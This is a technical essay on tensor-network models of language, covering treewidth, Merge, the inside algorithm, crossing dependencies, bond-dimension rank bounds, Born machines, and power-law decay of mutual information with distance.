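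Treewidth expresses this difference in a single number. To find it, one covers the network with overlapping groups of tensors. Both ends of every bond must lie together in at least one group, and the groups must themselves form a tree in which those containing any given tensor are connected. The width of such a cover is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width possible. For the Einstein question, four groups in a row are enough:

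{M₁, M₂} – {M₂, R, P} – {M₂, P, M₃} – {M₃, P, M₄}

The largest has three members, so the treewidth is at most 2. It is exactly 2, because only loop-free networks have treewidth 1. In general, a tree with extra links has a treewidth of at most m + 1, where m is the largest number of extra links alongside any one branch. The sentence about Ángel has more loops than the Einstein question but the same treewidth.

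### Movement without a loop

*Mathematical Structure of Syntactic Merge* (Marcolli, Chomsky and Berwick, 2023) gives an algebraic account in which movement always produces a tree. Merge is commutative, because {α, β} and {β, α} are the same set. It is not associative, as the two readings of "old book shop" illustrate. The binary trees it builds have no left-to-right order, and a separate process, externalization, puts the words in order.

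Merge acts on a workspace, a collection of such trees. External Merge joins two separate trees. Internal Merge, which produces movement, takes a part out of a tree and joins it to what remains. For the Einstein question, the steps are:

1. Start with {Einstein, {should, {play, violin}}}.
2. Take out "should" and close the gap, leaving {Einstein, {play, violin}}.
3. Merge the two pieces into {should, {Einstein, {play, violin}}}.

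The authors use a Hopf algebra for this, a structure with one operation that combines objects and another that lists the ways to split them. Here the splitting operation lists every part that can be taken out of a tree and what remains, so the algebra already includes the step of removing the lower copy.

The result has no loop because the final tree does not record where "should" started, although the sequence of steps does. Gallego and Orús's network must include this information because the network has to make "Has Einstein played violin?" more probable than "Has Einstein play violin?".

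The two accounts also use different ideas from physics, although both mention renormalization. Gallego and Orús use the term for coarse-graining, in which a phrase keeps its category but loses its details. Marcolli and colleagues borrow the algebra that physicists use to organise recursive calculations in quantum field theory. In their model, everything that Merge has built remains available for later steps, whereas coarse-graining discards details. Their trees also have no phrase labels, so nothing in them corresponds to the value of a bond.

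Their theory describes which structures Merge can build and by what steps, but assigns no probabilities. In *Encoding syntactic objects and Merge operations in function spaces*, Marcolli and Berwick (2026) describe a later version with filters, some specific to one language, that remove unusable structures after Merge has built them. In *Merge on workspaces as Hopf algebra Markov chain*, Marcolli and Skigin (2025) introduce probabilities, but for moves from one workspace to another. They find that the process does not settle on complete trees if all forms of Merge have equal weight. The cost functions that linguists usually propose do not correct this, but an additional criterion based on entropy does. None of this gives the probability of a word sequence, so the algebra neither supports nor contradicts Gallego and Orús's claim about loops in a language model.

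### One parse and all parses

Even without movement, a tree for each parse does not give a tree for the whole distribution, because a sentence's probability sums over all its possible trees. The number of binary trees over n words is the Catalan number (2n − 2)! / (n! (n − 1)!), which is 5 for four words and about 10¹⁵ for thirty.

For a PCFG, the inside algorithm computes this sum without listing the trees. Let I(i, j, A) be the probability that category A produces the words from position i to position j. For a single word, this is the probability of the rule that rewrites A as that word. For a longer stretch, the algorithm adds up every way to divide it in two:

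I(i, j, A) = Σ p(A → B C) · I(i, k, B) · I(k + 1, j, C), summed over k, B and C

The sentence's probability is I(1, n, S). A sentence of n words has (n³ − n)/6 combinations of a stretch and a dividing point, so the time grows with the cube of the sentence length. A twenty-word sentence has 1,330 combinations. With 30 categories, each combination requires up to 27,000 products, or about 36 million in total, compared with the sentence's 1.77 billion trees.

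The textbook sentence "astronomers saw stars with ears" shows where the saving comes from. Either the stars have ears or the astronomers used ears to see them. The algorithm first computes values for the shorter stretches:

- "with ears" as a prepositional phrase: 0.18
- "saw stars" as a verb phrase: 0.7 × 0.18 = 0.126
- "stars with ears" as a noun phrase: 0.4 × 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.01296

The verb phrase "saw stars with ears" then has probability 0.7 × 0.01296 + 0.3 × 0.126 × 0.18 = 0.015876, with one term for each reading. Multiplying by 0.1 for "astronomers" gives 0.0015876 for the sentence. Both terms use the value for "with ears", which the algorithm computes only once. In a tree tensor network, by contrast, each intermediate result is used in only one later calculation.

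Forcing the whole distribution into one fixed tree can require much larger bonds. For example, suppose an invented language has 100 words and only four-word sentences. Half its sentences have the pattern x x y y and half have x y y x, with x and y chosen at random. A PCFG needs about 200 symbols for this language, and each pattern separately has a tree whose bonds take at most 100 values. But every binary tree over four words in order has a branch that separates either the first two words from the last two, or the middle two from the outer two. Across either split, the two words on one side determine the other two in one of the patterns. The rank there is therefore 10,000, so any fixed tree must have a bond with at least 10,000 values.

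This problem does not arise in a language whose sentences all have the same tree shape. For other languages, "loop-free" describes the network of a single parse. The inside algorithm still makes the sum over parses tractable if a context-free grammar describes the language.

### Crossing dependencies in Swiss German

Some sentences do not fit a context-free grammar. In Swiss German, a subordinate clause can have the order "em Hans es huus hälfed aastriiche" (word for word, "Hans the house help paint"), which means "help Hans paint the house". "Hans" goes with "help" and "the house" with "paint", so lines joining each noun to its verb cross. Case marks the pairing, because "help" requires a dative noun and "paint" an accusative one.

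Shieber (1985) used this agreement to prove that no context-free grammar generates exactly the grammatical sentences of Swiss German. He considered clauses with m accusative nouns, then n dative nouns, then m verbs that take the accusative and n that take the dative. In a context-free language, every sufficiently long sentence contains one or two short stretches, close together, that one can repeat any number of times and still have a sentence. In these clauses, another whole group separates each group of nouns from its verbs, so if the groups are long, repeating nearby stretches cannot lengthen both the nouns and their verbs.

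Dutch has the same crossings without the case marking. Kallmeyer (2011) explains in *Natural Languages and CFG* that most reorderings of the nouns and verbs in a Dutch clause are also grammatical, with different meanings. The word sequences then only need equal numbers of nouns and verbs, which a context-free grammar can ensure. Such a grammar would generate the correct sentences, but its structures would not pair each noun with its verb.

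The bond size a tensor network needs depends on how many noun-verb pairs cross. Suppose a clause has k nouns followed by k verbs, and each noun can be dative or accusative. If the verbs came in the reverse order, a tree could join the last noun to the first verb and work outwards, and no branch would carry more than one unmatched case. In the Swiss German order, every binary tree that keeps the words in sequence has a branch with at least a third of the words on each side. That branch separates at least 2k/3 nouns from their verbs, so its bond needs at least 2 to the power 2k/3 values, which is 4 for three pairs and 256 for twelve. Grammar sets no limit on k, but people rarely produce clauses with more than a few such pairs.

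A different tree could join each noun directly to its own verb and use small bonds throughout. Its branches would cross when drawn above the sentence, because some phrases would be discontinuous. A PCFG does not allow such phrases, but the crossings do not make the network harder to contract.

### How often dependencies cross

Researchers count crossing links in dependency treebanks, where every word but one is linked to its head, the word it depends on. A sentence is projective if each word and everything below it in the tree form an unbroken stretch of text. This is almost the same as having no crossing links. "I think a person arrived who you know", an example from Yadav and colleagues, is non-projective because "arrived" interrupts the phrase "a person who you know". They note that Merge without movement produces only context-free languages and projective trees, so the share of non-projective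 sentences indicates how often the simplest syntactic network is not enough.

In *Mildly Non-Projective Dependency Structures*, Kuhlmann and Nivre (2006) found that 15% of 4,393 Danish structures and 23% of 73,088 Czech ones were non-projective. Only seven of the Danish structures and 312 of the Czech ones contained a phrase with more than one gap.

Newer counts vary greatly with the language and with the annotation. *The expected sum of edge lengths in planar linearizations of trees* (2022) compares translations of the same text into 20 languages under two annotation styles. One style prefers content words such as nouns and main verbs as heads, and the other prefers function words such as prepositions and auxiliaries. The following shares of non-projective sentences come from its counts:

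| Language | Content words as heads | Function words as heads |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.7% | 5.5% |
| English | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Czech | 10.4% | 13.4% |
| German | 13.7% | 27.7% |
| Hindi | 25.7% | 56.4% |
| Chinese | 0.6% | 58.0% |
| Japanese | 0.3% | 64.2% |

Both columns use the same Japanese sentences, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of heads. English figures vary too. *Global Transition-based Non-projective Dependency Parsing* (2018) gives a rate below 1% for standard conversions of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of parsed English. Gómez-Rodríguez and Alemany-Puig (2026), in *Formal Constraints on Dependency Syntax*, warn that annotators who regard projectivity as desirable may look for projective analyses even where others would be more natural. They also cite a figure of almost 75% non-projective sentences for an Ancient Greek treebank that includes poetry.

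Crossings are still much rarer than chance would produce. *Are crossing dependencies really scarce?* (2017) finds that English sentences have on average about 0.9% of the crossings expected if their words were shuffled and the links between them kept, and Dutch sentences about 6.8%.

This rarity may also explain why phrases with two gaps are so uncommon. Yadav and colleagues compared real trees with random ones that had the same rate of crossings and similar shapes. They found little evidence that real trees avoid multiple gaps more than the random ones do. They attribute the limits on crossings mainly to how hard sentences with crossings are to process. On that view, networks for ordinary sentences would have small treewidth, but no rule of grammar would guarantee it.

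Finding the best tree takes longer when links may cross. For a sentence of n words, standard methods find the best projective tree in time that grows as n³. According to Gómez-Rodríguez and Alemany-Puig, allowing one gap per phrase, provided separate phrases do not interleave, raises this to n⁷. For twenty words, n³ is 8,000 and n⁷ is 1.28 billion. A different restriction, that all links crossing a given link share an endpoint, covers more real sentences, and the time grows only as n⁴, which is 160,000 for twenty words. A moderate departure from context-free grammar therefore need not make parsing impractical.

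### Links that syntax trees leave out

Most treebanks cannot show how many loops language needs, because their annotation rules give each word a single head and forbid cycles. In "Noam wants to leave", Noam is the subject of both verbs, and recording both relations would close a loop between "Noam", "wants" and "leave". The Danish treebank contains secondary dependencies, but Kuhlmann and Nivre counted only the primary ones.

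Pronouns add further links. In "The lawyer told her brother that she had sold his car", "her" and "she" can refer to the lawyer and "his" to the brother. A bond above "she had sold his car" that records only the category "clause" cannot make "she" and "his" agree with the people they refer to. Recording whether each of the two people is male or female multiplies the bond's dimension by four, from 30 to 120 for a grammar with 30 categories. With six people, the dimension would be 1,920. All pronouns for one person can share the same information, so the dimension depends on the number of people, not the number of pronouns. But these links continue across sentences, and a model that also tracks what each person has done needs many more values.

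Gallego and Orús allow for some of these relations, listing agreement and c-command among the dependencies that can add a bond. C-command is a relation between positions in a syntax tree that helps determine, for example, which noun "himself" can refer to. They do not discuss reference between sentences.

They also propose a network for dependency grammars that has loops at every scale. It resembles a MERA (multiscale entanglement renormalization ansatz), a network from quantum physics that adds tensors between neighbouring branches at each level of a tree. Dependency grammar does not itself require these loops, because if each word depends only on its head, the network for a given dependency tree has the shape of that tree. A head with several dependents then needs a tensor with more than three indices. Loops appear when the model also relates separate branches, for instance if the choice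 of subject directly affects the choice of object.

A network of this kind has many loops but is still easier to contract than a square grid. A cut from top to bottom crosses only one or two bonds at each level, and the number of levels grows with the logarithm of the sentence length. With one bond per level and D = 30, the cut has 30⁴, or 810,000, settings for a sixteen-word sentence, and about n to the power 4.9 for a sentence of n words. Contraction therefore takes polynomial time for a fixed D, but far longer than contracting the tree for a single parse.

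## What do the bonds of a chain store about earlier words?

A chain has no loops, so contracting it takes little computation when its bonds are small. But any dependency between two words has to pass through every bond between them, so each bond must be large enough for all the dependencies that cross it.

### Bond dimension as a rank

If we cut a sequence of n words after word t, we can write the probability tensor as a matrix Pₜ with a row for each possible past (w₁, …, wₜ), a column for each possible future (wₜ₊₁, …, wₙ), and their joint probability in each cell. The rank of Pₜ is the smallest bond dimension at this cut that can represent the tensor exactly.

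In any chain that represents Pₜ exactly, the dimension D of the bond at the cut must be at least the rank of Pₜ. Contracting all the tensors to the left of the cut gives a matrix L with a row for each past and D columns. Contracting those to the right gives a matrix R with D rows and a column for each future. Since Pₜ = LR, its rank is at most D.

The standard construction by repeated singular value decomposition reaches this minimum. Each decomposition factors a matrix as USWᵀ, where the columns of U and of W are perpendicular unit vectors and S is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, called singular values. The number of singular values is the rank of the matrix.

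1. Factor P₁, which has V rows, as U₁S₁W₁ᵀ. U₁ is the first tensor, and the first bond has r₁ values, where r₁ is the rank of P₁.
2. The remainder S₁W₁ᵀ has r₁ rows. Move the index w₂ from the columns to the rows, which gives a matrix with r₁V rows, and factor that matrix. Its U, with the row index split into a bond value and a word, is the second tensor.
3. Continue to the last word. The final remainder is the last tensor.

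The second bond has as many values as the rank of P₂. Multiplying the matrix in step 2 on the left by a matrix that contains a copy of U₁ for each value of w₂ gives P₂. The columns of this multiplying matrix are still perpendicular unit vectors, so the multiplication preserves the rank. The same is true at every later step, so a single chain reaches the minimum at all cuts at once. Glasser and colleagues use this fact to equate the smallest exact bond dimension of a whole chain with the highest rank over its cuts.

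Each row of Pₜ corresponds to one past, and dividing the row by its sum gives the probabilities of all futures after that past. If two pasts lead to the same probabilities, their rows are proportional and together add at most one to the rank. A bond of minimal size therefore carries only the differences between pasts that affect what comes next.

### Subjects, verbs and the words between them

Take a language with two equally likely sentences, "the dog near the trees barks" and "the dogs near the trees bark". At the cut before the verb, the non-zero part of the matrix is:

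| Past | barks | bark |
|---|---|---|
| the dog near the trees | 0.5 | 0 |
| the dogs near the trees | 0 | 0.5 |

The rank is 2, and the mutual information between past and future is 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5)), or 1 bit. The bond after the first "the" needs only one value, because both sentences start with that word. The four bonds between the first noun and the verb need two values each. The plural noun "trees" is next to the verb but occurs in both sentences, so it gives no information about the verb's form.

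Adding tense, chosen independently of number, gives four sentences. They are "today the dog near the trees is barking", "today the dogs near the trees are barking", and the same two with "yesterday" and "was" or "were". The matrix before the auxiliary verb has four non-zero rows and four non-zero columns, with a single 0.25 in each, so its rank is 4 and the mutual information is 2 bits. The seven bonds of this chain have dimensions 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1. The dimension doubles after the first noun and falls to 1 after the auxiliary, since the last word is always "barking".

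The matrix for two independent dependencies contains every product of an entry from one matrix with an entry from the other, so their ranks multiply and the bits needed to store them add. Ten independent two-way choices that are all open at the same cut need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, bond values. If each sentence contains only one of the ten, the ranks add instead, and 20 values are enough.

The rank can be smaller than the number of distinguishable pasts. "Deer" is both singular and plural, so suppose "barks" and "bark" are equally likely after "the deer near the trees". If each of the two dog sentences has probability 0.4 and each of the two deer sentences has probability 0.1, the three rows are (0.4, 0), (0, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.1). The third row is a combination of the first two, so the rank is still 2. The mutual information falls to 0.8 bits because "deer" doesn't help predict the verb form.

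Rank also doesn't measure how strong a dependency is. If speakers of the two-sentence language chose the wrong verb form 40% of the time, the rows would be (0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3). The rank would still be 2, although the mutual information would be only 0.03 bits. The singular values, however, are 0.5 and 0.5 with strict agreement, but 0.5 and 0.1 with these errors. Discarding the 0.1 changes every entry to 0.25 and makes the verb independent of the noun. For real text, small singular values matter more than the exact rank, because sampling noise alone can give a table of counts full rank.

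### How much information can cross a bond

A bond with D values can carry at most log₂ D bits of mutual information between the words before it and the words after it. In a non-negative chain, this is because the bond value is a hidden state, and past and future words are independent once that state is known. The past therefore cannot give more information about the future than about the state, whose entropy is at most log₂ D bits.

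A chain with negative entries has no hidden state, because its bond values have no probabilities. The bound still holds, but the proof has to use the rank. Let x stand for a past and y for a future. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] ≤ log₂ Σ p(x, y)² / (p(x) p(y))

The last sum equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared distance between the joint distribution and the product of its marginals. It is also the sum of the squared entries of the matrix Q(x, y) = p(x, y) / √(p(x) p(y)), and therefore the sum of the squared singular values of Q.

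Q is the probability matrix with its rows and columns rescaled, so it has the same rank and at most D non-zero singular values. None of them exceeds 1. For any unit vectors u and v, uᵀQv is the expected value of f(x)g(y), where f(x) = u(x)/√p(x) and g(y) = v(y)/√p(y). Both f and g have a mean square of 1, so the expected product is at most 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The squares of the singular values therefore sum to at most D, and the mutual information is at most log₂ D.

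Strict agreement reaches the bound of log₂ 2 = 1 bit, since Q is the identity matrix. With 40% errors, the singular values of Q are 1 and 0.2. The bound from χ² is then log₂ 1.04, or 0.06 bits, and the true value is 0.03 bits.

The result sets a minimum size for a chain that reproduces a given amount of dependence. Ten bits of mutual information across a cut require at least 1,024 bond values, and 100 bits require about 10³⁰. *Tensor networks and efficient descriptions of classical data* (Lu, Kanász-Nagy and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the information between blocks of text grows almost in proportion to their length. If so, this minimum matters for long texts. A chain can also need many bond values when the mutual information is small, because the probability table can still have a high rank.

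For Born machines, the rank argument gives a weaker limit. Their probabilities are the squares of a chain's entries, written ψ(x, y) for a past x and future y. Squaring a sum over D bond values gives a sum over pairs of values, so the probability matrix can have rank up to D². The rank argument by itself would therefore allow up to 2 log₂ D bits.

A different argument restores the limit of log₂ D:

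- For each past x, the numbers ψ(x, y), rescaled to length 1, form a vector in a space of at most D dimensions. This space is the same for all pasts.
- Let k(y) be the squared length of the projection onto that space of the unit vector for future y. These numbers sum to the dimension of the space, which one can take to be D, and p(y | x) is never larger than k(y).
- Define a fixed distribution q(y) = k(y)/D. Then p(y | x) is at most D · q(y) for every past.
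- Mutual information never exceeds the average over pasts of Σ p(y | x) log₂ [p(y | x)/q(y)], whatever distribution one chooses for q. Here that average is at most log₂ D.

Physicists derive such limits from entanglement entropy, the entropy of the squared singular values of ψ. In *Mutual Information Scaling for Tensor Network Machine Learning*, Convy, Huggins and colleagues (2021) note that this definition applies to any tensor, whether or not it describes a quantum object, and that the entropy is at most the logarithm of the bond dimension. They also show that to classify data probabilistically, a tensor network needs at least as much entanglement as there is mutual information in the data set.

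### Negative entries and hidden states

The singular value construction usually produces tensors with negative entries, even though every probability in the table is non-negative. If a signed chain uses the same tensor at every position, its formula is

f(w₁, …, wₙ) = αᵀ A(w₁) A(w₂) … A(wₙ) ω

with one D × D matrix per word, a starting vector α and a final vector ω. Miller, Rabusseau and Terilla (2021), in *Tensor Networks for Probabilistic Sequence Modeling*, point out that a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine whose transitions carry numerical weights, computes its output by the same rule.

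The weights may cancel, which reduces the number of bond values needed but makes the model hard to train. A small adjustment to one matrix can give some sequence a negative "probability". Miller and colleagues explain that no algorithm can decide for every weighted automaton whether it ever outputs a negative number. Requiring all entries to be non-negative prevents negative outputs but turns the model into a hidden Markov model, which can need more bond values than the rank.

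To see why, take a language of eight equally likely sentences of the form "in spring we eat peas". Each food is available in two consecutive seasons:

| | rhubarb | peas | plums | parsnips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| summer | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| autumn | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| winter | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |

Glasser and colleagues use this matrix, up to scaling and the order of the columns. The spring and autumn rows have the same sum as the summer and winter rows, so winter = spring − summer + autumn. The rank is 3, so a signed chain needs three bond values. It represents winter by the coefficients 1, −1 and 1 on spring, summer and autumn.

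A non-negative chain needs four hidden states, one for each of the sentences pairing spring with rhubarb, summer with peas, autumn with plums and winter with parsnips. If one state contributed to both "spring … rhubarb" and "summer … peas", it would also give a positive probability to "summer … rhubarb", which the language excludes, and the chain has no negative terms to cancel that probability. The same conflict arises for any two of the four sentences.

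Geometrically, the four rows, rescaled into probabilities, lie in a plane. The part of that plane where no probability is negative is a square, with the four seasons at its corners. A signed chain only has to span the plane, which takes three vectors. In a hidden Markov model, the prediction after each past is a weighted average of the states' own predictions, so the states' predictions must enclose all four corners while staying inside the square. Three states form at most a triangle, which cannot do this. The non-negative bond dimension therefore depends on how many corners it takes to enclose the predictions, whereas the signed dimension depends on how many dimensions they span. Glasser and colleagues give a similar matrix, based on a regular pentagon, that has rank 3 but needs five non-negative bond values.

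### Where squaring helps and where it hurts

A Born machine allows cancellation without producing negative probabilities. Its probabilities are its squared entries divided by their sum. Contracting the chain with a copy of itself gives this sum and, according to Miller and colleagues, takes on the order of VD³ operations per word.

*Language as a Matrix Product State* (Pestun, Terilla and Vlassopoulos, 2017) applies the same idea to text of any length. It assigns one matrix to each word and represents a phrase by the product of its words' matrices. Two constraints on the matrices ensure that the probability of a phrase equals the total probability of all the longer phrases that extend it by a given number of words on each side.

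The bond dimension of a Born machine depends on the rank of a matrix of square roots of probabilities, where one may choose the sign or complex phase of each root. This matrix can have a higher or lower rank than the matrix of probabilities. Two small example matrices from Glasser and colleagues, with three pasts and three futures, differ only in their first entry. Dividing each matrix by the sum of its entries gives probabilities.

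- With rows (2, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), the first row is the sum of the others, so the rank is 2. For real square roots, the second and third columns would force the first row to be a sum or difference of the other two. Its first entry would then be 0 or ±2 instead of ±√2. A real Born machine therefore needs three bond values. A complex one needs two, because 1 + i has a squared magnitude of 2.
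- With rows (4, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), the rank is 3. The roots are (2, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), which have rank 2, so a real Born machine needs only two values.

The first matrix describes an ambiguous past, like "the deer near the trees", whose continuation probabilities are a mixture of those for two other pasts. Chains that give probabilities directly can represent this mixture without another bond value, but a Born machine may need one because it adds entries before squaring.

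Glasser and colleagues prove that these differences can grow without limit. Each row of the following table describes a different family of distributions over 2N binary symbols:

| Representation with a small bond | D | Other representation | D required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed chain | 3 | Non-negative chain or Born machine | at least proportional to N |
| Non-negative chain | 2 | Real Born machine | at least the number of primes up to 2ᴺ⁺¹ |
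| Real Born machine | 2 | Non-negative chain | at least N |
| Complex Born machine | 2 | Real Born machine | at least N |

For the second family with 20 symbols, a non-negative chain with two bond values describes a distribution for which a real Born machine needs at least 309. A signed chain never needs more bond values than a non-negative chain, or more than the square of the number that a Born machine needs. There is no similar limit on how many values a non-negative chain or a Born machine needs relative to a signed chain.

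These results concern exact representation. Glasser and colleagues leave open how far they apply to approximations, though their experiments give some indication. They fitted chains to six small data sets that included family histories, medical records and congressional votes. At equal bond dimension, Born machines and locally purified states both fit the data more closely than non-negative chains. Locally purified states extend Born machines by giving each tensor a further index and summing over it after squaring. For any table, a locally purified state needs no more bond values than a non-negative chain or a Born machine, and it can still be trained efficiently. The comparison measured fit to the training data, and none of the data sets was text.

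### What a single bond value means

As with the toy language, inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse on any bond does not change the model's distribution. Physicists call this gauge freedom. For a bond of dimension D, the inserted matrix has D² adjustable entries, so the distribution leaves 10,000 numbers undetermined when D is 100.

This choice does not affect the rank at each cut, the singular values of Pₜ, the mutual information or the probabilities of futures after each past, since all of these come from the probability table itself. It does change the entries of individual tensors and, in general, those tensors' singular values.

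Tarasov and colleagues note that requiring the tensors to satisfy orthogonality conditions restricts the freedom and gives a canonical form. The singular value construction satisfies such conditions, and when the singular values at a cut are all different, it fixes each bond value up to a sign (or a phase, for complex tensors). When some are equal, it does not. In the two-sentence language, both singular values are 0.5, and these two descriptions of the bond are equally valid:

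- "dog" gives the vector (1, 0) and "dogs" gives (0, 1), so each bond value stands for one grammatical number.
- "dog" gives (0.71, 0.71) and "dogs" gives (0.71, −0.71). The first bond value is the same for both nouns, and the second records the contrast between them in its sign.

With matching vectors for the verbs, both versions give "the dog near the trees barks" a probability of 0.5 and "the dog near the trees bark" a probability of zero. A large first bond value after singular nouns therefore reflects one choice of tensors, not the language. In every exact chain, though, the bond needs two values and distinguishes "dog" from "dogs".

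Non-negative chains allow less freedom. With strict agreement and two hidden states, one state must correspond to the singular and the other to the plural. But if speakers choose the wrong verb form 40% of the time, at least two interpretations fit. The hidden state can be the number of the subject, with the error occurring at the verb, or the form of the verb, which the speaker selects, sometimes wrongly, right after the noun. Both models give every sentence the same probability, so no amount of text could show which is correct.

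### Shared continuations in a density matrix

Bradley, Stoudenmire and Terilla (2019), in *Modeling Sequences with Quantum States*, avoid some of this arbitrariness by studying a matrix computed directly from the distribution. They take the positive square root of each probability and split every sequence into a prefix a and a suffix b. The reduced density matrix for prefixes is

ρ(a, a′) = Σ √( p(a, b) p(a′, b) ), summed over b

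A diagonal entry ρ(a, a) is the total probability of prefix a. An off-diagonal entry is large when two prefixes are common and have similar continuations, a similarity that the diagonal entries don't measure. In the two-sentence language, "dog" and "dogs" each have probability 0.5 whether or not the verb agrees, but the off-diagonal entry is 0 with strict agreement, 0.49 with 40% errors and 0.5 when the verb is independent of the noun.

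In *Language Modeling with Reduced Densities*, Bradley and Vlassopoulos give an example with four equally likely phrases: "big mountain", "tall mountain", "cold winter" and "chilly winter". In the matrix for the adjectives, every diagonal entry is ¼. The entries that link "big" with "tall" and "cold" with "chilly" are also ¼, and all the others are zero.

"Big" and "tall" have identical rows because the same noun follows both. The matrix has two non-zero eigenvalues, both 0.5. Its eigenvectors can be chosen so that one combines "big" and "tall" and the other combines "cold" and "chilly". The corresponding matrix for nouns has the same two eigenvalues, with "mountain" and "winter" as eigenvectors. Pairing the eigenvectors correctly recovers all the phrase probabilities, so a bond of dimension 2 is enough for four adjectives. The pairing is unique only when the eigenvalues differ, and here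 they are equal.

*At the Interface of Algebra and Statistics* (2020) further breaks down the matrix for suffixes into a sum with one term per prefix. It then adds only the terms for prefixes that end in a given word, which gives a matrix describing what follows that word.

The eigenvectors also provide a way to train a chain. Bradley and colleagues start with short prefixes, compute the reduced density matrix from a sample of sequences, and keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors form a tensor that maps the previous bond value and the next symbol to a new bond value. They repeat this process at each position, so training takes a fixed number of steps, and it needs no random initialisation. They hypothesise that the small eigenvalues they discard are mostly sampling error.

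Bradley and colleagues test the method on strings of 16 binary digits with an even number of ones. A prefix affects the rest of the string only through whether its own number of ones is even or odd, so every bond needs two values. With complete data, the tensor for the second digit groups 00 with 11 and 01 with 10. Each later tensor switches between even and odd whenever the next digit is 1. They call these tensors "summarizers".

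With incomplete data, the grouping can be unbalanced. Suppose that 00 occurs with six different suffixes in the sample and 11 with four, and that they share three of them. The part of the density matrix for these two prefixes is then proportional to

```
6 3
3 4
```

The squared entries of its leading eigenvector give 00 a weight of 66% and 11 a weight of 34%, but the correct weights are equal. If each prefix occurred with five suffixes and the two shared at least one, the weights would be equal even though most of the possible strings were missing from the sample. The chain can therefore give the correct probability to strings that weren't in the sample.

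Bradley and colleagues used this analysis to predict the trained chain's error from the sample size. For samples of up to 20% of the 32,768 even strings, the prediction agreed well with the average over ten training runs. The test favoured the method because they fixed the bond dimension at two, the correct value for this language, and the prediction used some quantities measured in the experiments.

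They also suggest that the interactions between prefixes and suffixes can serve as a proxy for the meaning of a text. Each eigenvalue reflects both how often a pattern occurs and how strict it is, so eigenvalues alone don't reliably show which interactions matter. In the two-sentence language with 40% errors, the eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.01. A language with no errors in which only 1% of sentences are plural has the same eigenvalues to two decimal places. Discarding the smaller eigenvalue removes a weak tendency from the first language but every plural sentence from the second.

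## Does the network's shape explain how dependence falls with distance?

The dependence between two words usually weakens at each tensor on the path that joins them. It therefore falls faster with distance in a text when these paths lengthen faster. Gallego and Orús argue that branching syntax trees keep the paths short, and that this explains why words far apart in a text are still statistically related.

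### Exponential decay in a chain

Suppose a sequence of 0s and 1s starts with either symbol with equal probability, and each later symbol repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. Two symbols d places apart are equal with probability (1 + 0.8ᵈ)/2, which is 0.9 for neighbours, 0.55 at distance 10 and almost exactly 0.5 at distance 50. If the symbols count as +1 and −1, their correlation is 0.8ᵈ.

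The number 0.8 is the second-largest eigenvalue, λ₂, of the transition matrix, which holds the probabilities of moving from one symbol to the next. The largest eigenvalue of such a matrix is always 1 and corresponds to the long-run frequencies of the symbols. The contributions of the other eigenvalues shrink with every step, and λ₂ determines how fast the slowest of them shrinks.

Lin and Tegmark (2017), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, prove that the mutual information between two symbols of such a Markov process falls exponentially, as λ₂²ᵈ. The square appears because a weak correlation contributes roughly its square to the mutual information. Their proof bounds the mutual information by what they call rational mutual information, which is the χ² of the previous section. They treat the two as equal when dependence is weak. The mutual information (with natural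 logarithms) approaches half of χ² instead, but this doesn't change the rate of decay.

The theorem assumes that every state can eventually lead to every other and that the process does not cycle with a fixed period. Without these conditions, the mutual information can level off at a constant. In the chain for "he never sings", for example, the verb would still agree with the subject after any number of adverbs. No Markov process with finitely many states produces a power law, in which dependence falls as a fixed power of distance.

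A second theorem extends the result to HMMs. The hidden states form a Markov process, and the words cannot share more information than the states that emit them. Chains with negative entries and Born machines behave the same way if they use one tensor at every position. Summing that tensor over its word index (after squaring, for a Born machine) gives a matrix that replaces the transition matrix, and the ratio of its two largest eigenvalues normally determines how fast dependence falls with distance.

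### Power laws in a balanced tree

Lin and Tegmark also study a simple grammar that repeatedly replaces each symbol with q new ones. After u rounds, the sentence has qᵘ symbols. With q = 2, the replacements form a perfectly balanced binary tree.

Two words at distance d in this tree typically have their nearest common ancestor about log₂ d levels up. The path between them climbs to the ancestor and descends again, so it has about 2 log₂ d steps. If each step multiplies the correlation by 0.8, the correlation at distance d is

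0.8^(2 log₂ d) = d^(2 log₂ 0.8) ≈ d^(−0.64)

The mutual information falls as the square of this, or about d^(−1.29). Exponential decay along the path becomes a power law in distance because the path's length grows only logarithmically with distance.

| Distance | Correlation in the chain | Correlation in the balanced tree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 64 | 0.0000006 | 0.07 |
| 1,024 | about 10⁻⁹⁹ | 0.01 |

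The tree values are typical, because neighbouring words can be different distances apart in the tree. In a balanced tree of eight words, the first and second words are two steps apart, but the fourth and fifth are six steps apart because they meet only at the root. Lin and Tegmark's formula averages over positions, and a simulation with the probabilities above agrees closely with it.

They conclude that some PCFGs produce power laws. Others do not, since every HMM is equivalent to a right-branching PCFG. Their proof also relies on a tree that grows evenly. They extend the argument to general grammars less formally, by noting that any context-free grammar can be rewritten so that each rule produces at most two symbols. This rewriting makes the trees binary but not necessarily balanced.

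Gallego and Orús reach the same two laws from tensor-network theory. They give the path length in the balanced tree as log₂ d, leaving out the factor of 2 for going up and down, which changes the exponent but not the form of the law.

### Power laws in text

Lin and Tegmark measured the mutual information between characters in 100 MB of Wikipedia, 114 MB of French text and 27 MB of articles from the magazine Slate. In all three samples, it fell roughly as a power law with the distance between characters. However, poems appeared to dominate the long-range information in the French sample, and HTML-like markup dominated it in the Wikipedia sample.

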